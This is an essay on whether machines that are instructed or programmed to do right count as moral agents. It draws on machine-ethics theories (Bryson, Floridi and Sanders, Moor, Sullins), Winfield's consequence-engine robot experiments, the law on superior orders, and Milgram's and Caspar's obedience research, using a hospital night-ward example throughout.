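# Performing a moral action and being a moral agent: whether machines that are instructed or programmed to do right are moral agents

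## What separates a moral action from a moral agent

Moral agency is the capacity to act with regard to right and wrong and to answer for what one does. Ordinary adults have it. On the usual view infants, animals and tools do not, although they can all help or harm people. Machines have made this boundary harder to draw, because engineers can now build devices that avoid injuring people, or go to their aid, without a human operator. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to build and understand such devices, disagree about whether a machine that does right is itself a moral agent, or whether the moral agents are instead the people who built or instructed it.

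A moral action is an act that someone or something selects from several possible ones, and that others can judge morally better or worse than the rest. A moral agent, in the full sense, can act for moral reasons, which are considerations that count morally for or against an act. It is also morally responsible for what it does, meaning that it is a fitting target of praise or blame. A moral patient is one whose wellbeing others must morally consider. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

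### The night ward

At three in the morning, a hospital patient wakes up frightened and alone. A carer with other work to do comes to the bed and stays until the patient is calm.

The carer might be a nurse who decides to stay, or one who would have continued her round if her supervisor hadn't ordered her to stay. The carer could also be a robot. It might be a general-purpose ward robot that stays because a member of staff ordered it to, or one that stays without an order because its makers designed it to keep frightened patients company.

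Suppose the patient calms down equally fast in all four versions. The result is the same, but the nurse who decided to stay seems to deserve a kind of credit that the robots do not. It is hard to say whether the nurse under orders deserves it too.

### Performing the act and answering for it

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson sets three conditions for a moral action. First, the situation must allow the agent more than one possible action. Second, a society must consider at least one of those actions more socially beneficial than the others. Third, the agent must be able to recognize which action society approves of and act on that information. "Agent" here means anything that brings about a change, as in "chemical agent".

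Here too, "moral" means only "open to moral assessment", so a nurse who sees the patient's fear and walks off has also performed a moral action, though a bad one.

A night light beside the bed may calm the patient as much as any carer, but its glow is not a moral action because the light has no alternatives. A robot whose battery dies next to the bed stays with the patient all night, but it fails the recognition condition, as the light does. A nurse who decides to stay meets all three conditions, and so does a nurse under orders, who could refuse or leave unnoticed. A robot built to stay also meets them, provided that it can detect distress and select staying over its other tasks because of it. Bryson has no doubt that people can train or program machines to recognise more and less acceptable actions and to use the difference in selecting what to do.

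The robot that is ordered to stay is the doubtful case. If it registers only a command and a bed number, all it recognises about staying is that somebody asked for it. Bryson's wording leaves open whether a supervisor's order can substitute for society's approval.

These conditions are deliberately undemanding. An agent can satisfy them without understanding why staying is better and without caring about the patient. They also make morality depend on whatever a given society approves of, which will trouble anyone who thinks a whole society can be wrong. Such a critic can replace "a society considers better" with "is better" and keep the rest.

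Much of the later argument depends on Bryson's claim that whoever takes a moral action is not necessarily the moral agent. Bryson defines a moral agent as something that a society deems responsible for its actions, and a society can decline to hold whoever performed the action responsible.

Young children can perform moral actions before society holds them fully responsible for what they do. A four-year-old who leaves her toys to sit with a frightened brother could have kept playing, and she knows that her family thinks better of her for her choice. If she bites him instead, her parents will scold her, but neighbours and courts will look to the parents. Bryson allows that a dog can also be good or bad when it obeys or breaks a norm that people have trained it to recognise, provided that it has shown it can select between the relevant behaviours. The case is stronger if the dog behaves as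 though it expects a scolding. But if the dog kills a child, its owner may have to answer for negligence or manslaughter, as the owner of a car might. A robot can be in the same position as the dog, able to do better or worse by a standard it can detect, while a person remains responsible. Bryson thinks that people should keep machines in that position because designers control what they build, but this is a recommendation that does not follow from the definitions alone.

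On this account, a community confers moral agency, and nobody can find it by inspecting a machine's internal workings. Households and civilisations differ in how much they blame children and pets. As children grow up, their claims to be treated as responsible become harder to refuse and safer to grant, and the law eventually recognises those claims at an age that varies from place to place. Manufacturers tend to sell machines in their final form, so a ward robot has no comparable path to being treated as responsible.

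### Two meanings of "moral agent"

Bryson uses the term "moral agent" for those whom a community holds to account, while other philosophers use it for those with a certain capacity. For Brey (2014), an agent is a moral agent when moral considerations guide its intentions and the actions that follow from them. This requires moral deliberation, or reasoning about the right thing to do in a given situation, which in turn requires knowledge of right and wrong. It does not require praise or a community, so a hermit could be a moral agent in Brey's sense with no one around to hold him responsible.

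Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, by contrast, treats accountability as central to what the term means. Bryson's definition describes what a society does, whereas Himma asks when praise and censure would be rational. The two can differ because a society can be mistaken in holding someone responsible, as when staff on a ward blame a nurse for one patient's panic while she was resuscitating another. If a society began to hold ward robots answerable for their conduct, the robots would become moral agents in Bryson's sense, but whether blaming them made sense would remain an open question.

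People often treat the capacity and the standing as the same thing, partly because the usual theory of responsibility links them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of responsibility share three requirements: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences and the ability to consider them, and freedom to choose how to act. Knowledge and free choice closely resemble the capacities that Brey describes. In a normal adult, the ability to weigh moral considerations is much of what makes blame fair, so the same person qualifies under both meanings and people can use one term for both in everyday speech.

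The capacity to act for moral reasons and being held accountable can occur separately. A ten-year-old may sit with a frightened grandparent for the same reasons that would move an adult, yet be too young for a court to try. Conversely, the law holds companies to account, although philosophers dispute whether a company deliberates at all.

The ambiguity of "moral agent" causes real confusion about machines, because people can seem to contradict each other when they are using the term in different senses. One person might deny that a hospital robot is a moral agent, meaning that it would be absurd to punish it, while another insists that it is one, meaning that its software weighs the patient's distress against its other tasks. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two founders of machine ethics who contributed to Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial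 Moral Agents*, avoid this confusion by addressing both senses. They hold that an ethical machine can make ethical decisions and act on them but lacks the qualities that enable people to be morally responsible. They welcome this limitation because they want a machine's designers and builders to be blamed for its misconduct.

### Floridi and Sanders: agents without minds

A more radical proposal separates moral agency from both responsibility and deliberation. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count any agent capable of such an action as a moral agent. On this view, which they describe as "mind-less morality", a moral agent needs neither free will nor mental states.

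"Agent" has a stricter meaning in this definition than in Bryson's. For Floridi and Sanders, an agent must be interactive (it and its surroundings act on each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (its experience can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another). This sense of autonomy is closer to the computer scientist's than to the moral philosopher's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer scientists call a system autonomous when it can carry out complex tasks for long periods without human involvement, while moral philosophers apply the term to a person who acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own.

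In their view, whether a thing has these properties depends on which of its features the observer considers. They call a chosen set of observable features a level of abstraction. An owner, a mechanic and an insurer, for example, can describe the same car with hardly a fact in common. A clearer example is a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie devised around 1960 from some 300 matchboxes, one for each position on the board. Coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves, and the operator draws one at random. After a defeat, the operator removes a bead for each move the machine made. After a draw or a win, the operator adds some. In time the machine stops losing. An observer who watches many games sees a player that changes how it plays with experience, so at that level the machine is an agent. If the observer also takes the rule about the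 beads into account, they see one fixed procedure applied to the changing contents of the boxes, and at that level the machine is not adaptable and so is not an agent.

In Floridi and Sanders's main argument, an observer watches two hospital carers, H and W, through a camera. Both respond to the patient's condition, make flexible decisions based on old and new information, and revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. These are surely moral actions, so H and W are surely moral agents. One of them is a human being and the other is an artefact, but Floridi and Sanders argue that an observer who cannot tell which is which has no grounds for counting only one as a moral agent.

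They concede that praising or blaming software would be ridiculous, and respond by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source. To be responsible, it must also have the right intentional states, which roughly means that it must have meant to do it. Oedipus, who killed his father while doing his best to avoid it, is accountable but not responsible. A search-and-rescue dog is a source of good when it finds a buried survivor, even though the dog treats the search as a game. People can modify, disconnect or delete an accountable machine without any thought of punishment, much as they would raise the banks of a river that floods.

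One objection to Floridi and Sanders's standard is that it counts too many things as moral agents. By their standard, an email filter is a moral agent, and a bad one if it blocks too many wanted messages, while a program that learns to play noughts and crosses behaves unethically if it keeps losing for so long that the game doesn't sell. Floridi and Sanders accept this larger class of moral agents as the main drawback of their view. They can fairly reply that the class is still limited, because requiring interactivity, autonomy and adaptability together excludes rocks, clocks and most other things. They add that parents judge the conduct of toddlers who are not yet responsible for it, so there must be more to moral assessment than assigning responsibility.

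That last point is right, but it supports less than they want it to. Bryson's terms already cover the toddler and the dog, as performers of moral actions who are not moral agents. The camera doesn't help much either, because the dispute is about whether the carer has reasons for acting and what they are, and the camera hides this. If an observer can't tell two carers apart, the reason may be the camera's limits rather than any likeness between the carers. Floridi and Sanders answer that nobody has guaranteed access to an agent's inner states, but people still infer one another's reasons from what they say and how they behave over time, as courts do every day.

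Letting moral agency depend on the level of abstraction is also somewhat odd. A ward robot that learns would be a moral agent for the patient but not for the engineer who has read its code, and the manufacturer could end its agency by publishing the code. Floridi and Sanders deny that the choice of level is arbitrary, since observers can compare levels and rank them for a given purpose. But their vocabulary mostly postpones the question about the night ward. If the robot learns, it is a moral agent alongside the nurse, and we still have to ask which of the two is responsible and deserves any credit. Their view is useful in practice, however, because it lets a hospital trace harm to a machine and correct the machine before anyone has settled who, if anybody, is to blame.

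### Moor's four kinds

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), gave up looking for a single threshold and distinguished kinds of ethical agent.

An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Formosa and Ryan point out in *Making Moral Machines* that the label stretches the word "agent" badly, because a kettle that can burn your hand would qualify, and a kettle does not act in any meaningful sense.

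An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine, for example, hands over the right sum because its designers made sure it would. Its behavior is consistent with honesty, although nothing inside it represents honesty.

An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what should be done, including when principles conflict. Moor's example was the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult built-in laws against harming people before they act. In 2009 Moor still considered a sophisticated machine of this kind futuristic. Formosa and Ryan describe a cruder one that they think engineers could already build, a driverless car programmed to maximise total happiness. When it cannot avoid a crash, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number.

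A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements across a wide range of situations and can often justify them. It also has consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts and aims that are about something) and free will, which people usually attribute to one another. Moor's example is a normal adult human being, and he gives no example of a machine of this kind.

In an earlier version of the scheme, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. The distinction is still useful on a hospital ward. A robot that parks itself beside whichever bed the crying comes from is an implicit agent. A robot that represents the patient's fear as a reason to stay, and weighs it against a call for help from the next room, is an explicit agent. Moor says that explicit agents act from ethics and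 not merely according to it, which raises the issue of acting for the right reason.

Moor would judge the competence of explicit agents by their record and, above all, by how well they justify their decisions. If a robot's justifications were as persuasive as those of good human judges, that would be evidence that it was competent in that area, but not that anyone should blame it when it went wrong. Moor would hold such a machine causally responsible and then repair it, which is very nearly what Floridi and Sanders mean by accountability.

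### Winfield's robot and the hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small robot that can serve as a test of these definitions. It relies on a "consequence engine", a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that runs while the robot moves and predicts the result of each action it might take next.

They explain the principle with an imagined scene in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible moves. For each move, the engine predicts the outcome for the robot and for the person, and scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

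| Robot's next move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

The robot then chooses its move by a short rule. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it takes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the move that leaves the person in the least danger. Here the person's danger is 10 in three rows and 4 in the other, so the robot moves ahead right and accepts a low-speed collision. Under the same rule, if every move left the person's danger at 10, the robot would choose a move that is safe for itself.

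The three researchers ran the experiment with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the consequence engine, which ran on a laptop connected over WiFi. A second robot, H, stood in for the person. H drove straight ahead and swerved around obstacles, but could not detect the hole. Every half second the engine simulated about thirty possible moves for A, looking ten seconds ahead. Instead of the four-row table, the programmers gave A a pull towards its own destination and a stronger pull towards H that applied only when the simulation showed H in imminent danger.

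When A was alone, it steered around the hole every time. When H was also in the arena, A left its course in every run and drove into H's path. This made H swerve clear of the hole, and A then resumed its journey.

The researchers next added H2, a second stand-in for a person, and started H and H2 at equal distances from the hole. According to Winfield's blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), A saved one of the two in 16 of 33 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 it saved neither, although there was time to save one. The videos showed that A failed because it started towards one robot, then turned towards the other and ran out of time. Its successes were due to noise, as small differences in starting position and timing sometimes led the engine to flag one robot's danger before the other's.

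A meets Bryson's requirement for alternatives, since it has about thirty every half second and would select a different one in a different scene. Its actions can also be ranked morally if H is treated as the person it represents, although in fact nobody was in danger and there was no hole. A has no representation of what society approves of, but it has danger scores and a rule that gives the person's score priority, written by people who had society's preference in mind. That is probably enough for Bryson's recognition condition, which requires only that the agent can pick out the approved action and act on the information. So with one robot to save, A performs a moral action, or a faithful model of one.

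The verdict is less favourable when there are two to save. Almost anyone would rank saving one above saving neither, but A could not act on that comparison. Its engine started afresh every half second with no memory of its previous selection, so nothing kept A on the course it had begun.

In a 2015 Robohub article, *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Winfield classed the robot as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme because it simulates consequences and uses an ethical rule to choose between them. Winfield denied that it was a full ethical agent, since it cannot justify its decisions afterwards and its hard-coded rules compel it to decide as it does, and calls it an "ethical zombie". Even calling it explicit is generous, because it considers only physical danger and has no competing principles to reconcile. It could equally be called a sophisticated implicit agent. When the magazine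 Elektor asked whether a robot that makes no moral judgements of its own can be ethical, Winfield replied that being programmed to behave ethically "does not mean you are not ethical", but added that adults can choose whether to behave ethically and these robots cannot.

Whether A meets the first of Bryson's conditions depends on what "possible" means. If it means that A could have done something else in exactly the same circumstances, A fails the condition, because it had only one possible action. If it means that A has a repertoire of actions and selects from it according to what it detects, A meets the condition. Bryson's examples favour the looser reading, since an owner can call a dog good without showing that it has free will.

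A plainly lacks the standing of a moral agent. It would be silly to reproach A for the 14 runs in which it saved neither robot, and it is up to the people who write its rules to fix the problem. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they deliberately left it out because they thought it required ethical rather than engineering grounds. They proposed that roboticists and ethicists design such machines together. A ward robot with a frightened patient at each end of the corridor would need the same kind of rule, and its makers or the hospital would have to supply it.

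## When the act was ordered or is part of a job

The nurse under orders would have continued her round if her supervisor hadn't told her to stay, so the supervisor seems to deserve some of the credit for the patient's better night. One could go further and treat the nurse as the supervisor's instrument while she sits there. On that view, she has more in common with a ward robot given the same order than with a colleague who chooses to stay.

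Lawyers and psychologists have examined this idea closely, though nearly always in connection with orders to do something terrible.

### Superior orders in law

When the Allies tried the Nazi leadership at Nuremberg, defence lawyers argued that most of the defendants could not be responsible because they had acted on Hitler's orders. The judges accepted that an order might reduce a sentence, but held that the true test of responsibility was "not the existence of the order, but whether moral choice was in fact possible". In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, turned this test into a rule. Under Principle IV of its *Formulation of the Nurnberg Principles*, someone who commits an international crime on the orders of a government or a superior is still responsible for it, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

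The International Law Commission debated superior orders for two days in June 1950. On 14 June, Jesús María Yepes said that a soldier who would risk his life by refusing an order cannot really refuse, and that a man is responsible only if he is free to choose. Roberto Córdova thought that a man must act rightly even if it costs him his life. According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 47th meeting* (1950), Ricardo Alfaro pointed out the next day that people could disobey even under a dictator, since Rommel had thrown into the fire an order from Hitler to massacre captured commandos. Rommel commanded an army, however, so he was in a better position to refuse than the private soldier Yepes had in mind. James Brierly, who proposed the proviso, explained, "Where there was no moral freedom there could be no guilt." His colleagues adopted the proviso by nine votes to three.

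Yepes and Córdova disagree about how terrible the alternative to obeying must be before it no longer counts as a choice. But even Yepes based his case largely on the danger of refusing, not on the order itself. Under Principle IV, a subordinate is a person who receives an order and can normally at least obey or refuse it.

By contrast, under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, an order relieves a subordinate of responsibility only if he had a legal obligation to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available mainly for war crimes. Threats fall under a separate article on duress, which covers only someone who acts reasonably to escape imminent death or serious injury and does not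 intend a greater harm than the one he is avoiding.

Article 33 was a compromise between two camps of negotiators, as Fin-Jasper Langmack recounts in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*. One camp wanted no such defence. The other, led by the United States, argued that armies need soldiers who obey with little questioning, and that soldiers in the confusion of combat often can't tell whether an order is legal. The court's judges first discussed the article in 2024, in three pages of an 822-page judgment, and they thought the defence team had not substantiated the claim anyway. So there is little case law to show how the article works.

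Principle IV concerns whether the subordinate could have acted differently, while Article 33 concerns whether he could tell that the order was unlawful. He need not be a lawyer to benefit from Article 33, but he must be able to understand what the order requires and to recognise one that nobody could lawfully give. In one of the later Nuremberg trials, judges essentially acquitted commanders who had used prisoners of war to build fortifications, because the law was unclear. In 1921, however, a German court did not excuse officers who had fired on the lifeboats of a hospital ship.

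Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, distinguishes two ways orders work on people. A guidance order supplies a rule to someone who is unsure what to do, and may persuade him that the act is permissible or even required. A coercive order works through pressure, either because the subordinate fears punishment or because training has made obedience nearly automatic. Vallini calls the automatic kind "instinctive obedience" and treats it as the real basis of the defence in Article 33. Soldiers drill so that they will not stop to think, and it would be unfair for a court to ignore this. But this leniency does not apply when the soldier knows that the act is a crime, or when anybody would know it.

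Vallini also insists that an order can excuse a subordinate but never justify the act, which remains wrong. The only question is whether to blame the person who did it. This matters for the idea that a subordinate is an instrument, because an excuse such as Article 33 applies only to someone who could otherwise be blamed, and nobody blames a rifle for firing at a prisoner.

### Milgram's experiments

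A legal assumption that people under orders choose whether to obey does not show that they do. The best-known evidence that they might not comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram began at Yale in 1961.

Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer, as the "teacher", was to test a "learner" on pairs of words and give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and the shocks were fake, but the teacher heard him protest, scream and then fall silent. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used set prompts, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

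In the version that Milgram used as his baseline, 25 of 40 teachers went up to 450 volts. The more familiar figure of 65 per cent comes from versions in which 26 of 40 did. Psychiatrists who had read the plan expected a rate about 500 times lower. Milgram also ran more than twenty variations, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) brought them together from his notes and records.

| What Milgram changed | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
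|---|---|
| Baseline: learner audible in the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

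Across the 21 comparable versions of the experiment, 323 of 740 people (43.6 per cent) gave the maximum shock. The last row of the table shows that almost nobody did so when left to choose for themselves, so the orders plainly changed what people did. The effect of the orders also depended heavily on how close the victim was and whether anyone else refused. At least three people stopped in every version, so some people were able to refuse, but this does not show that everyone who continued could have done so.

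Milgram explained obedience by saying that people under authority enter an "agentic state". They stop seeing themselves as responsible for their actions and come to see themselves as agents for carrying out someone else's wishes. ("Agent" has its commercial sense here, as in "estate agent", which is close to the opposite of its meaning in "moral agent".) If Milgram was right, the nurse under orders is a kind of instrument, at least in her own eyes. But as Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* points out, he had no independent evidence that the shift in responsibility took place, and his theory could not explain why other people in the same situation refused. The theory also fits poorly with the table, since someone who attended only to the experimenter would hardly notice whether the learner was next door or at arm's length.

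In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue instead that people were "engaged followers" who knew what they were doing, and went on because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the value of the research. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam who collected the data above.) Recordings show teachers sweating, arguing and trying to get out of continuing, which suggests that they heard the learner. Teachers tended to go along when the experimenter said that the experiment required them to continue, but typically refused when he said that they had no choice. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, concludes that the teachers "obeyed everything except orders". That goes a little too far, because the experimenter saved the bluntest prompt for last, so only people already close to stopping heard it.

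Engaged followership has problems too. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, asked people to follow harmful instructions in an online version of the task, presented either as neuroscience or as less prestigious social science. People continued for longer when it was presented as neuroscience in the first two studies, but not in the third. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists further objections, including a recent experiment in which people obeyed just as often when they thought they were taking part in a commercial marketing test, even though marketing seems unlikely to strike anyone as a noble cause.

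The most recent evidence complicates both accounts. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 of the original sessions and checked whether teachers followed all five steps Milgram had laid down for each shock, such as reading out the question and announcing the voltage. None of the fully obedient teachers did so throughout. They broke the rules in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, while teachers who eventually refused broke them in 30.6 per cent of theirs before refusing. The most common violation by the obedient teachers, which nobody had told them to commit, was reading the next question while the learner was still screaming, so that he could not hear it and was bound to fail.

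Kaposi and Sumeghy think that the experimenter's silence as the memory test broke down trapped the participants and compromised their freedom to choose. They may be right, but the tapes record behaviour, not motives, and panic, callousness or a wish to get it over with could all have produced the same behaviour. The tapes do show that the people who went to 450 volts added something of their own, which rules out the view that an obedient person simply carries out an order unchanged.

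### How obeying feels

People who have obeyed a bad order have a motive to say they didn't feel responsible, so it helps to have a measure that doesn't depend on asking them. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar used one based on a timing illusion called intentional binding. If a person presses a button and a tone follows a quarter of a second later, she experiences the press as slightly later than it was and the tone as slightly earlier, so the two seem closer together. *The psychology of volition* explains that the effect reverses when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes her finger move involuntarily. Psychologists therefore use the perceived gap as a rough measure of her sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, with a shorter gap indicating a stronger feeling.

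In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar and colleagues put volunteers in pairs. One volunteer could earn a small sum by pressing a key that took a little money from the other or gave her a painful but harmless shock. In some trials she chose which key to press, and in others an experimenter told her. A tone followed each press, and she estimated the delay. The delay seemed longer to volunteers when they were following orders than when they chose freely, although in both cases they pressed the key themselves and did the same kinds of harm. Their brains also responded more weakly to the tone when they were following orders.

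Later experiments found the same result, but not in everyone. *Only giving orders?* (2018), by the same group, found the difference whether or not the press led to a shock. It also found that people who gave the orders had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose and acted for themselves. It is therefore possible that nobody in a chain of command feels like the author of the act. In a 2021 brain-imaging experiment, *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, the effect varied so much from person to person that the average was weaker, and some people had about the same sense of agency under orders as when they chose freely.

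According to Lawfare, Caspar has since argued that we should believe perpetrators who say they were just following orders. Perhaps we should believe them about how obedience felt, but a weaker feeling of agency doesn't mean a person had less agency, just as a driver who feels in control after three glasses of wine may not be. Volunteers in these experiments could tell what they were doing and to whom. The measure covers a fraction of a second after the key press and can't show whether the person could have refused. If anything, the findings give people in hierarchies a reason to distrust the feeling that an act belongs to someone else.

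### The executioner of Paris

Most people who act on instructions do so at work, not under threat or in a laboratory. The nurse's supervisor didn't need to raise his voice, because sitting with frightened patients is part of a nurse's job. This suggests another way instructions might matter morally. Perhaps a role has its own morality, so that a person acting within it is responsible only for doing the job well.

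The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum tests this view in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) through the career of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson executed criminals for Louis XVI, then the king himself, and later the revolutionaries as they fell out with one another, serving each government with the same professional skill. Applbaum gives him the sort of defence that lawyers give for misleading a court on a client's behalf. The defence is that Sanson does not murder people, because murder is not the name for what an executioner does. It adds that if executioners acted on their own opinions, the state would be at their mercy.

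These arguments have some force. Courts and hospitals work only if most people in them do their part without reopening every question, and a judge who ignored every law she disliked would be dangerous. But if the arguments justify what the lawyer does, they seem to justify what Sanson did too, even in the weeks when he beheaded dozens of people after grossly inadequate trials. Applbaum concludes that a role cannot ordinarily make it permissible to do something to a person that would otherwise be wrong. An execution is still a killing, and the condemned person can still ask why it is acceptable. A good answer, if there is one, will depend on whether the sentence was just rather than on Sanson's job.

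The patient's consent and the expected benefit mostly explain why surgeons, an apparent counterexample, may cut people open when the rest of us may not. A surgeon who operated without either could not justify the operation by citing her contract.

Roles do seem able to create duties, however. A visitor who hears the patient crying is allowed to feel sorry and walk on, but the nurse on duty isn't. That affects how much credit she deserves for staying. Patients thank nurses all the time and don't seem mistaken to do so, though on one view wages are the proper return for work the hospital pays her to do. Her pay explains why she is in the building at three in the morning, but not why she holds the patient's hand instead of filling in charts with her back to him, unless an employer can buy compassion. And some people become nurses partly because they want to be the one who stays. For them the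 wage makes the good act possible without being the reason for it, much as a grant makes research possible.

### Three choices

A person who acts on instructions at work does three separate things: she takes the job, complies with the order, and decides what the order leaves open.

Sanson's choice was mostly whether to keep his job. It was late to reconsider once a condemned man was on the scaffold, but he could have resigned between one regime and the next. Milgram's volunteers chose whether to comply at every switch. The third choice, how to carry out an order, is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the order, but every order leaves something undecided. St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, note that a US Army soldier who receives a problem and resources from a commander can work out and carry out a solution without further approval. Haslam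 and Reicher make the same point about Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. He devised the practical details himself, and defied his superiors when he thought they were too soft.

A nurse told to "stay with the patient in bed six" must still make most of the decisions herself, such as whether to talk or keep quiet, whether to turn on a light, and when the patient is calm enough for her to leave. She could follow the order exactly and still make him feel worse. So she may deserve a good deal of credit for how she stayed, even if she deserves none for the decision to stay.

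According to a common argument, an order neither creates nor removes moral agency in a human being, because she can always choose whether to comply. The order reaches her through her understanding, so she has to grasp what her supervisor wants and then either do it or not. Someone who was already a moral agent therefore remains one, and a small child, for instance, does not become one by being told what to do.

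The word "always" is too strong. A superior may deceive a subordinate about the facts, so that she complies without knowing what she is doing, or may threaten to kill her. Vallini's drilled soldier may fire before he has thought at all. We rightly blame people less in such cases, and sometimes not at all. They lose some or all of their responsibility for that act, but they keep the capacity to act for moral reasons. A soldier with a gun to his head is weighing his life against someone else's, which is serious moral reasoning. Instinctive obedience comes closest to bypassing moral reasoning, but even then he is still legally expected to recognise an obvious atrocity. The argument therefore holds as a claim about this lasting capacity, but it doesn't show that everyone who obeys is fully to blame.

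Ordered good deeds also don't necessarily deserve as much credit as ordered bad deeds deserve blame. A person who obeys a terrible order overrides strong reasons to refuse, whereas a nurse who obeys a kind order has no reason to refuse. She would obey whether she was caring, timid or bored, so we learn very little about her from her compliance. We would learn more from what she does when her supervisor tells her to leave a patient who badly needs her.

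A machine has fewer of these choices. A hospital buys a ward robot and switches it on, so the robot does not choose to take the job. In the simplest case, it does not choose to comply either, because its program connects the command to the behaviour. If it rolls away despite the command, the staff will treat this as a malfunction, not as disobedience. But developers already train language models to refuse certain requests, and researchers have tested how people judge robots that disobey. A robot that stays when told to sit with a patient, but refuses when told to frighten one, does select between complying and refusing. The standard it applies still came from its designers, and whether that matters is a separate question from whether anybody gave it an order.

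The third choice is the one a robot can have to some degree. If it registers only a command and a bed number, it has little to fill in beyond the route. A better robot might adjust its distance, voice and length of stay to how the patient responds. Oddly, the robot designed to stay may have more to fill in than the robot under orders. Nobody has told it which patient needs company, or that anyone does, so it must identify the frightened person itself.

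A nurse agrees to be a nurse, agrees to stay with a patient, and chooses how to do it. Patients can hold her responsible for how she stays with them because she made the first two choices. The robot makes only the third, so it may be very good at comforting people without ever having agreed to comfort anyone.

### Sullins and the robot nurse

The philosopher John Sullins would say that this standard is too strict. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), he argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person, and his main example is a robot caregiver. He reasons that a human nurse is certainly a moral agent, so a machine that carries out the same duties will be one too if it meets three requirements.

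Sullins argues that a robot must be autonomous to be a moral agent, in the engineer's sense that no other agent or user directly controls it. Its behaviour must also be intentional, at least in the sense that people can explain it only by supposing that the robot is disposed to do good or harm. Finally, the robot must be in a position of responsibility, meaning that its behaviour makes sense only if we suppose it believes it has a duty to someone, such as a patient in its care. Sullins does not require these intentions or beliefs to be real in any deep sense, since nobody can prove that other humans have them either. It is enough that they are apparent and guide the machine through moral problems.

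Sullins builds on Floridi and Sanders but requires more than they do, since bacteria and computer viruses may be autonomous in this sense without being responsible moral agents. Sullins also answers the objection that a tool can't share in the credit, using the example of guide dogs. They are, in a way, a technology bred and trained for a purpose, yet people praise both the trainer and the dog.

The ordered robot may not meet the first requirement. Sullins excludes remotely controlled machines and machines that are temporarily behaving like them. A robot that goes to bed six and waits because someone pressed "go to bed six and wait" looks like a remotely controlled machine. This is less true the more the order leaves open. A robot told to "look after the patients tonight" would be about as free of direct control as a night nurse. The requirement excludes robots following detailed commands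 but not all robots following orders, which seems right. The robot designed to stay meets the requirement more easily because nobody is controlling it at the time.

The intentionality requirement is weaker than it looks because whether a robot meets it depends on the observer, as it does for Floridi and Sanders. An engineer who has read the code can explain the robot's behavior without mentioning intentions, while a patient may have no other way to explain it. Sullins replies that the level of description must be reasonable, and that people are still agents even though they too are products of upbringing and brain chemistry. That is a fair reply to someone who demands an uncaused will, but it doesn't explain why the patient's description should prevail over the engineer's when they are deciding whether the robot treated him well.

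St Amant and colleagues imagine a man, John, who acts freely and knows right from wrong but cannot care about anything. Even if John had behaved perfectly all his life, we would worry about leaving him among people we love. It would also be hard to hold him to account, because nothing we did would matter to him except as a change in his circumstances. They think today's robots are like John. They also ask what it would mean to blame a machine that is an exact copy of the culprit, or one whose software has changed since the incident.

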